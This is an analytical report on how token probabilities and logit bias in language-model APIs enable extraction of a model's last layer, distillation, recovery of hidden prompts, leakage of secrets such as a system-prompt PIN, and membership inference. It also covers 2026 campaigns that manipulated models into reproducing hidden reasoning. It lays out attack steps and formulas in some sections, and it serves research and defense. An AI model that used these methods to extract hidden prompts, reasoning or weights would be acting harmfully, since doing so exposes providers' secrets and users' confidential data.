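OpenAI's users noticed the change when their code stopped working. One developer described in *Logit_bias does not work now* how they had been adding 100 to the logits of certain tokens so that only those tokens would appear at the top of the list, a harmless way to compare a fixed set of labels. A participant in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* said the increase from 5 alternatives to 20 came at about the same time.

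OpenAI made the list of tokens longer but took away users' control over which tokens were on it. This helped most of the uses in the previous section, because the tokens they need are usually among the 20 most likely. It made the attack harder, because the attack needs the logits of the same few thousand tokens for every prompt.

The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can still recover the logits using logit bias alone, without logprobs, at roughly ten times the cost. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the original queries, but they still consider the threat serious enough to propose a noise-based defense.

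Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which they expected to prevent their attack. But a user can ban the model's top choice, then ban the token that replaces it, and continue until they have the order of the entire vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) showed that enough of these rankings reveal the hidden dimension and an approximate copy of the last layer, even without any probabilities. Two tokens with similar weights tend to move up and down the rankings together, so the correlations between ranks reflect the geometry of the weights.

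The attack would be slow through a ban list. The researchers tested it on Pythia 70M, a small open model. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so each ranking would take about 50,000 queries, and one of their tests used 65,536 rankings. A ban list is much safer than the old combination of logit bias and logprobs, but it does not hide the layer completely.

### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer is easy to attack because it only multiplies and adds. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, which don't preserve sums like 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer.

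Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a model's outputs lack the information needed to recover the layers beneath the last one, so a better algorithm would not help. Khilar built a small network with a nonlinear layer beneath the last one and found that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of that layer's matrices could change without affecting any output. The network's inputs used only 8 of 64 available dimensions, so weights that acted on the other 56 had no effect. Adding two neurons that canceled each other out widened the layer from 32 neurons to 34 and also left every output unchanged. Real models process far more varied inputs, so their outputs may determine more of their weights. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models as an open problem.

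The last layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 65B has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model's total. Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning this layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues similarly wrote in their 2024 paper that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model.

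The dimension itself is a modest trade secret because it is a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google don't disclose. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned that the recovered layer might make other attacks easier or reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. Many providers store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which restricts weights to a coarse grid of values. In principle, an attacker could use this restriction to find the one G that produces weights on the grid, although the general problem is computationally hard.

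These worries are so far hypothetical. The November 2026 survey *From Models to Services* still uses the 2024 attack as its example of exact extraction from production models. Protecting the last layer is a good reason to stop users from reading the logits of any token they choose, but it does little to justify withholding the top few logprobs.

### Low rank across whole sequences

The last layer limits the rank of the logits for one next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines whether a similar limit holds for everything a model might write after a prompt. It uses a much larger table, the extended logit matrix, in which each row is a history (the text so far) and each column is a possible continuation followed by one further token. For the history "The capital of France", the continuation "is the city of" and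 the token "Paris", the entry is the logit of "Paris" after "The capital of France is the city of".

A full row describes how the model would respond to every continuation of that history. If the table had rank d, then d numbers about any history, however long, would be enough to predict what comes next. The design of the last layer doesn't guarantee this, because the same history leads to a different hidden vector after each continuation.

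The researchers built such tables from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations for several open models, including versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba. To keep the tables manageable, they usually included only the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation. The singular values shrank steadily, with the i-th roughly proportional to

i^(−α)

where α was slightly above 1/2 for most tables and 0.536 for OLMo 7B. The value 1/2 is a threshold. Above it, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum even in an infinitely large table, so a fixed number of patterns can reach any given accuracy. Below it, the number of patterns needed grows with the table. For a version of OLMo 1B that had received no training, α was about 0.374, which suggests that training creates the structure.

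In one experiment, researchers used this structure to continue a prompt by combining the model's logits from other prompts, even ones made of scrambled tokens. The 15-token continuations followed the model's own distribution more closely than an earlier saved version of the same model did. But the researchers had to query the model with the target prompt to find the right mixture. They expect another model could supply the mixture, which would remove the need for that query, but they did not test this.

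The theoretical results matter more for deciding how much an API should reveal. Golowich and colleagues proved that if a model's extended matrix has rank exactly d, an algorithm can learn to imitate the model to within an average total variation distance of ε. Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The time and the number of queries grow only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/ε. Each query must return the logprob of every possible next token after a text the user chooses.

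Sampled text would not be enough to copy a model efficiently in the worst case. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity. In this problem, a bit shows whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, but the bit is sometimes flipped at random. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret set from random examples alone. Full probabilities would therefore make it feasible to copy some models that could not feasibly be copied from sampled text.

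Real models have only approximately low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty's *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the proof to that case, but assumes that the average error of the approximation falls like 1/d^C as the rank d grows, for some large constant C. On OLMo 2 1B, the researchers measured a rate of about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher, so the theorem does not cover this model, as the researchers acknowledge.

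They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and produced sentences such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". It had learned grammar and much vocabulary, but what it wrote didn't make much sense. The proofs are a reason to be cautious about full-vocabulary access, but we can conclude little from them about an API that returns 20 logprobs. There is no evidence yet that the method works on a large model.

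### Identifying a model from its outputs

Customers can also use the geometry that exposes the last layer to identify which model they are using. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) treated the space of a model's possible outputs as its signature. They found that a full list of logits from one checkpoint of Pythia 70M (a copy saved during training) fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it.

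This can reveal what kind of change a provider has made, which the one-token test of Chauvin and colleagues cannot do. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the whole space changes, the provider has retrained or replaced the last layer too. A small, low-rank change in the space would suggest LoRA, although the researchers left a practical test for that to future work.

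The signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has recovered the space can invent new outputs that lie inside it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore adds a second condition, that outputs must lie on the surface of a particular ellipsoid (an ellipse in many dimensions). Almost all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length shortly before the last layer, which places it on a sphere, and multiplying by the weights stretches that sphere into the ellipsoid.

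The toy model follows this rule because its three hidden vectors all have length 5. A forger who knew only columns A and B might submit their average, with logits of 7.5, 3.5, 0.5, −3 and −6.5. The average passes the first test because it is a mix of A and B. But its hidden vector, (3.5, 0.5), has a length of about 3.5, so a checker who knows the ellipse would reject it.

In tests on four open models, each model's outputs were always several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to the others'. The method even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

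The only known way to forge an output is to work out the ellipse first, which generally takes about d(d + 3)/2 genuine outputs, where d is the hidden dimension. The toy model requires 5, and a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse is harder still, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 64. The researchers estimated that the fitting would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but they extrapolated from models with dimensions of up to 256 and have not proved that there is no shortcut.

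They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs. But the check covers only one token at a time, so a dishonest user could join genuine outputs from different conversations into a sentence the model never wrote. The check also needs logprobs for the full vocabulary, and any change to them erases the signature, so a provider that added noise to protect its last layer would make the audit impossible.

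Rankings may offer a way around that conflict. In their 2026 paper, Finlayson and colleagues found that a ranked list of Pythia 70M's top 370 tokens, without probabilities, was often enough to rule out a closely related model. Recovering a useful approximation of the last layer took about 16,000 tokens. A provider could choose a length between the two and let outsiders verify the model without exposing its weights. But larger models need longer lists. Telling the base version of Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version took 2,481 tokens in the one case tested, more than the 20 that OpenAI returns.

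Some audits need no probabilities from the API. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text to check whether a provider is secretly answering some requests with a different model. It measures how surprising each response would be if the claimed model had written it. On 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The auditor presumably needs a copy of the claimed model to score responses this way, so the method suits open-weight models best.

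Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the benefits of exposing this geometry outweighed the harm, and that providers didn't need to change their APIs. They were probably right that the harm is small, but the benefits are still mostly potential because the identity checks need much longer lists of tokens than providers return. Customers of closed models can detect many changes from a few logprobs, but they usually can't tell which model has replaced the old one.

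## How much probabilities help someone copy a model's abilities

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and a rival can do the same through an API without permission. Probabilities are in principle better training material than text, but text alone seems to transfer most of an ability, so withholding logprobs probably slows distillers only a little.

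### What a student learns from one distribution

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the method under this name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained students to match a teacher's probabilities instead of only its top answer. In the running example, someone who samples one answer will most likely learn only that the model wrote Yes. The full distribution also shows that No was half as likely, that Maybe was a distant third, and that 996 other tokens had almost no probability.

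The difference matters at every training step. Training moves the student's logit for a token up or down in proportion to

target − student's probability

Suppose the student gives Yes a probability of 0.50. If the student trains on the teacher's distribution, the step for Yes is 0.62 − 0.50 = +0.12. If it trains on a sampled token instead, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The step for Yes is then +0.50 in the 62% of cases where the teacher writes Yes, and −0.50, which is the wrong direction, in the other 38%. These steps also average +0.12, but it takes about 16 samples for the random error in the average to shrink to 0.12, the size of the correct step, and about 2,400 for it to shrink to 0.01.

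Top-3 access preserves most of this benefit in the running example. The steps for Yes, No and Maybe are exact, and the student has to estimate only how the remaining 0.03 of probability is divided among the other tokens.

Probabilities help less when the teacher is nearly certain, because a target of 1 for the sampled token is then almost the same as the teacher's own probability. A distribution also covers only one position, so it shows how the teacher might begin a solution but not what comes on the next line. A written solution of 200 tokens gives the student 200 training examples, each following from the teacher's earlier steps. Text also works for any student, whereas token probabilities need to be converted if the student's vocabulary differs from the teacher's.

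### A test with a small math model

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much of a skill a student gains from each kind of access, alongside a theorem on how much of the distribution top-K access hides. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with worked solutions. This raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and the improved copy became the teacher. Every student started from the original model. The researchers then calculated how much of the teacher's gain each student recovered:

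ability recovered = (student's accuracy − 4.0) / (44.6 − 4.0)

A student that reached 26.9% had gained 22.9 of the 40.6 points, or 56%.

Some student models learned to match the teacher model's next-token predictions on text that the researchers supplied, and never saw the teacher solve a problem. Others trained on 2,000 solutions that the teacher wrote.

| What the student learned from | Text used | Accuracy | Ability recovered |
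|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia articles | 7.4% | 8% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia articles | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K probabilities | math problems | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | math problems | 26.9% | 56% |
| The teacher's written solutions | math problems | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions and logits | math problems and Wikipedia articles | 45.7% | 103% |

Students trained on top-K probabilities recovered 12%, but a student that read Wikipedia articles without any teacher recovered 8%, so the top-K probabilities may have taught almost nothing about math. Full logits on the same problems did far better. One possible reason is that the top 20 tokens left an average of 0.176 of this teacher's probability hidden, more than in the running example. Hiding the tail worked well against this narrow kind of copying.

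An API that returns logprobs for output tokens also returns the output. Even a user who could get only next-token probabilities could build a complete solution by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the prompt. Nie and colleagues treat this access as equivalent to having the written solutions.

Providers therefore need to know how much probabilities add to text that the distiller already has. The last two rows of the table come closest to showing this. Adding logits raised accuracy from 43.0% to 45.7%, but there were only three training runs of each kind, and the combined student also had extra text to learn from. The student trained only on solutions was already within 2 points of its teacher, which left little room for improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether someone with logprobs could have got the same result with 200 solutions instead of 2,000.

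Hiding the tail made no measurable difference on code. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, raised the share of its programs that passed the tests from 2% to 29%. Students given the top 20 probabilities recovered 46% of that gain and students given full logits recovered 44%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on the teacher's programs recovered all of the gain. Nie and colleagues suggest that math depends more on seeing the intermediate steps. This explanation fits both results, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

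### Close matches that don't transfer the skill

Distillers and defenders often measure a copy by how closely its probabilities match the teacher's. The usual measure is KL divergence,

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. It is zero when the two are equal. In the running example, a student that gave Yes 0.50 and No 0.43, and matched the teacher on everything else, would have a KL divergence of about 0.03.

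How closely a student matched the teacher's probabilities was a poor predictor of how much math ability it recovered. The student that learned from full logits on Wikipedia articles had an average KL divergence from the teacher of 0.032 on that kind of text, compared with 1.037 for the student with no teacher. This closed 97% of the gap, but the student recovered only 15% of the math ability. The student trained on written solutions was much further from the teacher, at 0.48, but recovered 96%.

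One student trained on top-K probabilities for Wikipedia articles recovered 28% of the math ability, even though its KL divergence from the teacher ended at 1.183, worse than with no teacher at all. In a related test, a student trained this way agreed with the teacher's first choice of token 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a method with a much lower KL divergence. The student had apparently learned which token the teacher preferred but badly misjudged the probabilities of unlikely ones.

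The mismatch arises partly because the researchers measured KL divergence on Wikipedia articles, and how well a model predicts those is a weak indicator of how well it solves word problems. Even so, a provider can't assume that hiding most of the distribution protects an ability, or that a more revealing interface lets someone copy it.

These experiments used small models, and the math and code results all come from one model family. The student also had the same size, vocabulary and starting weights as the teacher, so it lacked only what fine-tuning had added. A rival company's model would differ in all these ways. Nie and colleagues therefore think their results are probably close to the most that copying from logits alone can achieve. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, training on top-K probabilities left the student further from the teacher's distribution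 than it would have been without a teacher, while full logits brought it slightly closer. They did not measure the student's skill in that test.

### What distillers collected in 2026

The large distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 targeted text. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, based mainly on its own records, such as IP addresses and request metadata.

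As of 2025, Anthropic's API offered no logprobs, so the three companies presumably had only text to work with. They still found text worth collecting on this scale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accounts linked to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. They also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for training. Logprobs might have helped with the grading. Gulati and Wunder found that, with small open models, the probability of a "yes" verdict separates good solutions from bad ones better than the verdict itself.

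The campaign against OpenAI had a narrower target, the reasoning that its API normally hides. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, operators began in early July to manipulate its models into reproducing this reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

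| Disclosure | Scale | Reported effect of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | none given |
| OpenAI, September | over 15,000 accounts | campaign disrupted |
| Anthropic, October | tens of thousands of accounts banned | 90–99% less data harvested |
| OpenAI, November | thousands to tens of thousands of accounts banned each week | extraction success in internal tests down from 54.0% to 0.2% |

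The September account figure comes from The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), and Anthropic's estimate of the reduction comes from its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The November figures come from two news reports on an OpenAI post. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covers the bans in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers the tests in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

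Withholding token probabilities did not protect GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning. The model returns no logprobs, but attempts to extract its reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average. OpenAI reduced the rate to 0.2% in GPT-6.2 Astra by making the model and the systems around it better at resisting such requests. OpenAI's tests used six AI models as attackers, according to 凤凰网, and human attackers may find methods that those six did not.

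Both companies focus on reasoning because it makes better training material than answers do. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October post. OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning in cybersecurity tests. These comparisons measure only what the hidden reasoning adds to a summary, because measuring how much a student learns from the summary itself would require its score before distillation.

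许 describes several of Anthropic's defenses. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier context of a conversation with some newer models, which distillers had done to retry an extraction. Classifiers look for tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for many of the requests it blocks. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

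The 90–99% reduction in reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new defenses and doesn't know how long the improvement will last, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

### Defenses that fail after further training

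Extracting less of the teacher's reasoning doesn't necessarily make a student much weaker. OpenAI compared its students right after training them on the teacher's text, but a serious competitor would probably then use reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems with checkable answers many times and reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second stage can cancel out the effect of a defense.

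Distillation prepares a student for reinforcement learning by helping it find the right answer at least occasionally. A student that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on that success, so the teacher's text doesn't have to make the student reliable.

Javaheri and colleagues first tested antidistillation sampling, in which a provider alters its model's choice of words so that student models learn less from the text. They trained a student with 0.5 billion parameters on math solutions altered to different degrees. The mild and moderate versions made the student worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning it performed almost as well as a student trained on unaltered solutions. Only the strongest version did lasting harm, and it also reduced the teacher model's performance by 86%.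 Even the mildest version reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which the researchers consider too much for a commercial product.

They then tested the defense that providers actually use, which is to show a summary instead of the full reasoning:

1. A 14-billion-parameter teacher solved math problems, and another model summarized its reasoning.
2. A weak model with 3 billion parameters expanded each summary into a plausible full solution.
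3. The researchers trained one student on these reconstructions and another on the teacher's real reasoning.
4. Both students then received reinforcement learning.

The student trained on reconstructions was worse after step 3, but after step 4 the two students performed about equally well on the harder problem sets. The researchers got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They also tried Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full reasoning from it for comparison.

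The reconstructions only had to be as useful for learning as the hidden reasoning, not identical to it. Removing more information from the answers would make reconstruction harder but would also hurt legitimate users, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller does. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in refusing requests in a few dangerous fields and in detecting suspicious patterns across many requests, although distillers make detection difficult by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts.

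The students that received reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests covered only math. The 8.6-point gap that Anthropic measured on real software might remain after further training in a large model. But until someone tests that, a defense's effect on a freshly distilled student is weak evidence of how well it would work against a well-funded competitor.

### What would make logprobs matter more

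Withholding logprobs removes a supplement to distillation, but distillers can still train on the model's text, which matters more. In the math test, the teacher's written solutions were enough to recover nearly all of its skill, and with reinforcement learning a small student could do about as well from summaries as from full reasoning. The restriction would also achieve little because OpenAI's current interface returns logprobs only when reasoning is off, so they don't accompany the reasoning that distillers want most.

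The campaigns are weaker evidence that probabilities matter little, because distillers took what Anthropic sold, which was text from Claude. They might have taken logprobs too if they could. In theory, probabilities could also help a lot. Golowich and colleagues constructed models that would be infeasible to copy from sampled text but feasible to copy from full probabilities, though nobody has shown that a real language model has this property.

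A large efficiency gain from logprobs at frontier scale would overturn the conclusion. A researcher could test for one by training two students from a different model family on solutions written by a leading model. One student would get only the text, and the other would also get the top 20 logprobs at every token. Both should receive reinforcement learning afterward. The researcher should then compare how many solutions each student needed to reach the same score, since both might eventually reach it.

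If logprobs reduced the number of exchanges needed to copy a model by a tenth, a provider could largely ignore them when deciding how to prevent distillation. If they reduced it by a factor of ten, a campaign of 16 million exchanges could get the same result with 1.6 million, which would be cheaper and harder to detect. Withholding logprobs would then make copying ten times as expensive, a benefit comparable to the low end of what Anthropic reports for its new defenses.

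## How probabilities reveal hidden prompts and training text

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. A developer has written instructions that customers never see, such as which complaints to pass to a human. The bank's software also adds confidential data, such as the customer's account details, to the context (all the text the model reads before it answers). The model may also have memorized someone's private emails during training. Withholding logprobs makes the hidden instructions harder to recover word for word, but it does much less to protect the confidential data or the emails.

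### Why one distribution carries traces of the whole prompt

A model computes its hidden vector from all the preceding text, so changing one early word usually shifts every logit a little. Suppose the hidden instructions in the running example tell the model to talk like a pirate, which raises the probability of "Aye" from 0.00002 to 0.002. A user with top-3 access would see almost no difference. The KL divergence between the two distributions would be only about 0.007, because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. But the logprob of "Aye" would rise by 4.6, which is a strong clue to the hidden instructions.

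Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how long a word keeps affecting a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token distributions for the two versions at later positions. The KL divergence shrank with distance from the changed word, but many digits of the probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens.

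They then trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the probability distribution it produced. After training on 2.33 million prompts, the inverter exactly recovered 27% of new prompts from Llama 2 7B's probabilities and 23% from the chat version's. An inverter given the chat model's text instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly. Wrong guesses often had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

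The inverter did poorly unless it saw almost the whole distribution, so a top-20 list would not have been enough. Morris and colleagues got around such limits by using logit bias to find the smallest bias that makes a token the model's top choice. In the running example, Unsure overtakes Yes at a bias of about 4.13, so Unsure's logprob is −0.478 − 4.13, or about −4.6. Repeating the search for every token gives the full distribution even if the API never returns a logprob, but it takes a very large number of queries.

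### Combining several steps of an answer

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, made inversion cheaper and more accurate by using the same low-rank structure that exposes the last layer. Since a few thousand numbers determine the whole distribution, an attacker needs the logprobs of only a few thousand tokens:

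1. Choose a fixed set of tokens, slightly larger than the hidden dimension, and one reference token.
2. At each step of the model's answer, obtain the logprobs of those tokens and subtract the reference token's logprob. This gives the hidden vector, up to an unknown linear transformation.
3. Give the vectors from all the steps to a trained inverter, which writes its best guess at the prompt.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, each step would take about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277, so 21 steps would take fewer logprobs than one did before. More steps help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt as they answer. In one case, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear".

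The table shows how often each method exactly recovered a prompt given to Llama 2 Chat. Output-to-prompt is a 2024 method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov that uses only text.

| Method | Input to the inverter | Prompts similar to the training set | Coding prompts | Prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | one full distribution | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
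| Output-to-prompt | text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | one step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues | 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

These were mostly ordinary user requests. System prompts, the hidden instructions that developers want to protect, were much harder to recover. On one collection, the new method's token F1 (a score from 0 to 100 for how well the recovered words overlap with the real ones) was 38, compared with 25 for output-to-prompt. On a second collection, taken from OpenAI's GPT Store, the scores were 34 and 32, a difference within the margin of error. Logprobs therefore clearly help recover short requests, but their advantage for system prompts is uncertain.

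The method also needs logprobs for tokens the attacker chooses, and Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing logit bias blocks it. OpenAI's restrictions on logit bias already make the method hard to use on its API.

### What a short list of logprobs could reveal

The top 20 tokens can contain substantial information about the prompt. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) searched for the input that best explained a given output. They had the model's weights and varied how many logits they could see for each output token. The table shows how often they exactly recovered inputs of one to three random tokens from a model with 33 million parameters.

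| Logits visible per output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none (text only) | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| top 1 | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| top 5 | 19.5% | 85.7% |
| top 25 | 54.7% | 93.4% |
| all 50,257 | 99.9% | 96.2% |

Over 25 output tokens, the top 25 logits were almost as useful as those for the whole vocabulary. But this was an easy test. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, recovery fell from 42% for five-token inputs to zero for ten-token inputs, and real system prompts are usually far longer. The search also requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The results suggest that a better inverter might recover prompts from top-20 access, but nobody has shown such an attack on a commercial API.

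Attackers can learn a lot about hidden prompts from text alone. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reversed text from the target model, so it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next. Given a single answer, it works backward to a likely prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that an attacker seeking a system prompt can also collect many answers, because the same instructions precede every question. It may be even easier to trick the model into repeating its instructions, much as distillers got OpenAI's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning.

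### Secrets that leak through unrelated answers

A model can also reveal a secret while answering an unrelated question. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (November 2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and told the model not to reveal it. They then asked the model for ten random even numbers. The PIN slightly changed which numbers it tended to choose.

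An attacker who has the model's weights and knows the wording of the system prompt can exploit this by inserting each possible PIN, s, into the prompt and calculating how well it explains the list:

score(s) = (1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | prompt containing s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the list. The attacker adds up the scores from several lists and picks the PIN with the highest total. If each list were 1.6 times as likely under the true PIN as under a wrong one, 20 lists together would be about 12,000 times as likely.

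The researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities, and ranked 36 in the top five. Under the ordinary instruction, the attack picked the right condition out of five from a single list 79% of the time. Warning the model that someone would check its output for leaks lowered this to 44%, still above the 20% expected from guessing.

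The leak depends on randomness in the answer. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model gave nearly the same list every time, and the attack did no better than chance. The attack was also much weaker on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. The study tested only numeric secrets and numeric answers, so it doesn't show that a password would leak through an essay.

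Withholding logprobs would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker sees only text and calculates the probabilities with their own copy of the model. Keeping the weights secret is a much better defense, because the attacker would then have to score with a different model, which worked far less well. But if an API returns logprobs for text the user supplies, the attacker could score candidates without the weights, by submitting each candidate prompt followed by the observed list.

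Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested noise as a defense. While the model generated its lists, they added random noise to the logits of the 22 tokens it uses to write numbers. They measured the resulting loss in model quality as the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| | No noise | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINs recovered, noise on 22 tokens | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
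| Perplexity, noise on 22 tokens | 8.30 | 8.80 | 10.27 |
| Perplexity, noise on all tokens | 8.30 | 19.3 | 252 |

Adding noise to a few chosen tokens had far less downside than adding it to all of them, but the evidence that it protects the PIN is weak. The run without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy runs used 8-bit weights, so the researchers caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The main experiment, which also used 8-bit weights, recovered 48% of PINs without noise. At that rate, six attempts would produce at most one success about 13% of the time by chance, and none about 2% of the time. The stronger noise therefore probably helped, but the weaker noise may not have.

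The perplexity figures may also understate how much the noise degrades the output. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 typically multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 7, which could ruin a calculation even if it hardly affects a paragraph of prose. The study included no arithmetic tests. A provider would also have to know which tokens the secret affects, which is easier for a PIN than for a medical history.

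### Early attacks on training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a record or text was in a model's training data. It can expose private facts. For example, learning that a hospital trained a model on a patient's record reveals that the patient was treated there. Copyright holders can also use membership inference to check whether a company trained a model on their work.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, which give a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. They trained their own imitation models on similar data. Because they knew which records each imitation was trained on, they could learn how a model's outputs differ between records in its training data and other records. They then tried to defend two models, each with 100 possible labels, by returning less detail. The table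 shows how often the attack correctly identified whether a record was in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model returned | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| all probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| top 3 probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| probabilities rounded to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |
| only the top label | 66% | 73% |

Showing fewer probabilities or rounding them hardly helped. Returning only the label helped more, but the attack still worked because the models made fewer mistakes on records they had trained on. One shopping model in the study, trained on Google's platform, labeled 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones. Someone who guessed that a record was in the training data when the model labeled it correctly, and that it wasn't when the model got it wrong, would be right about 67% of the time.

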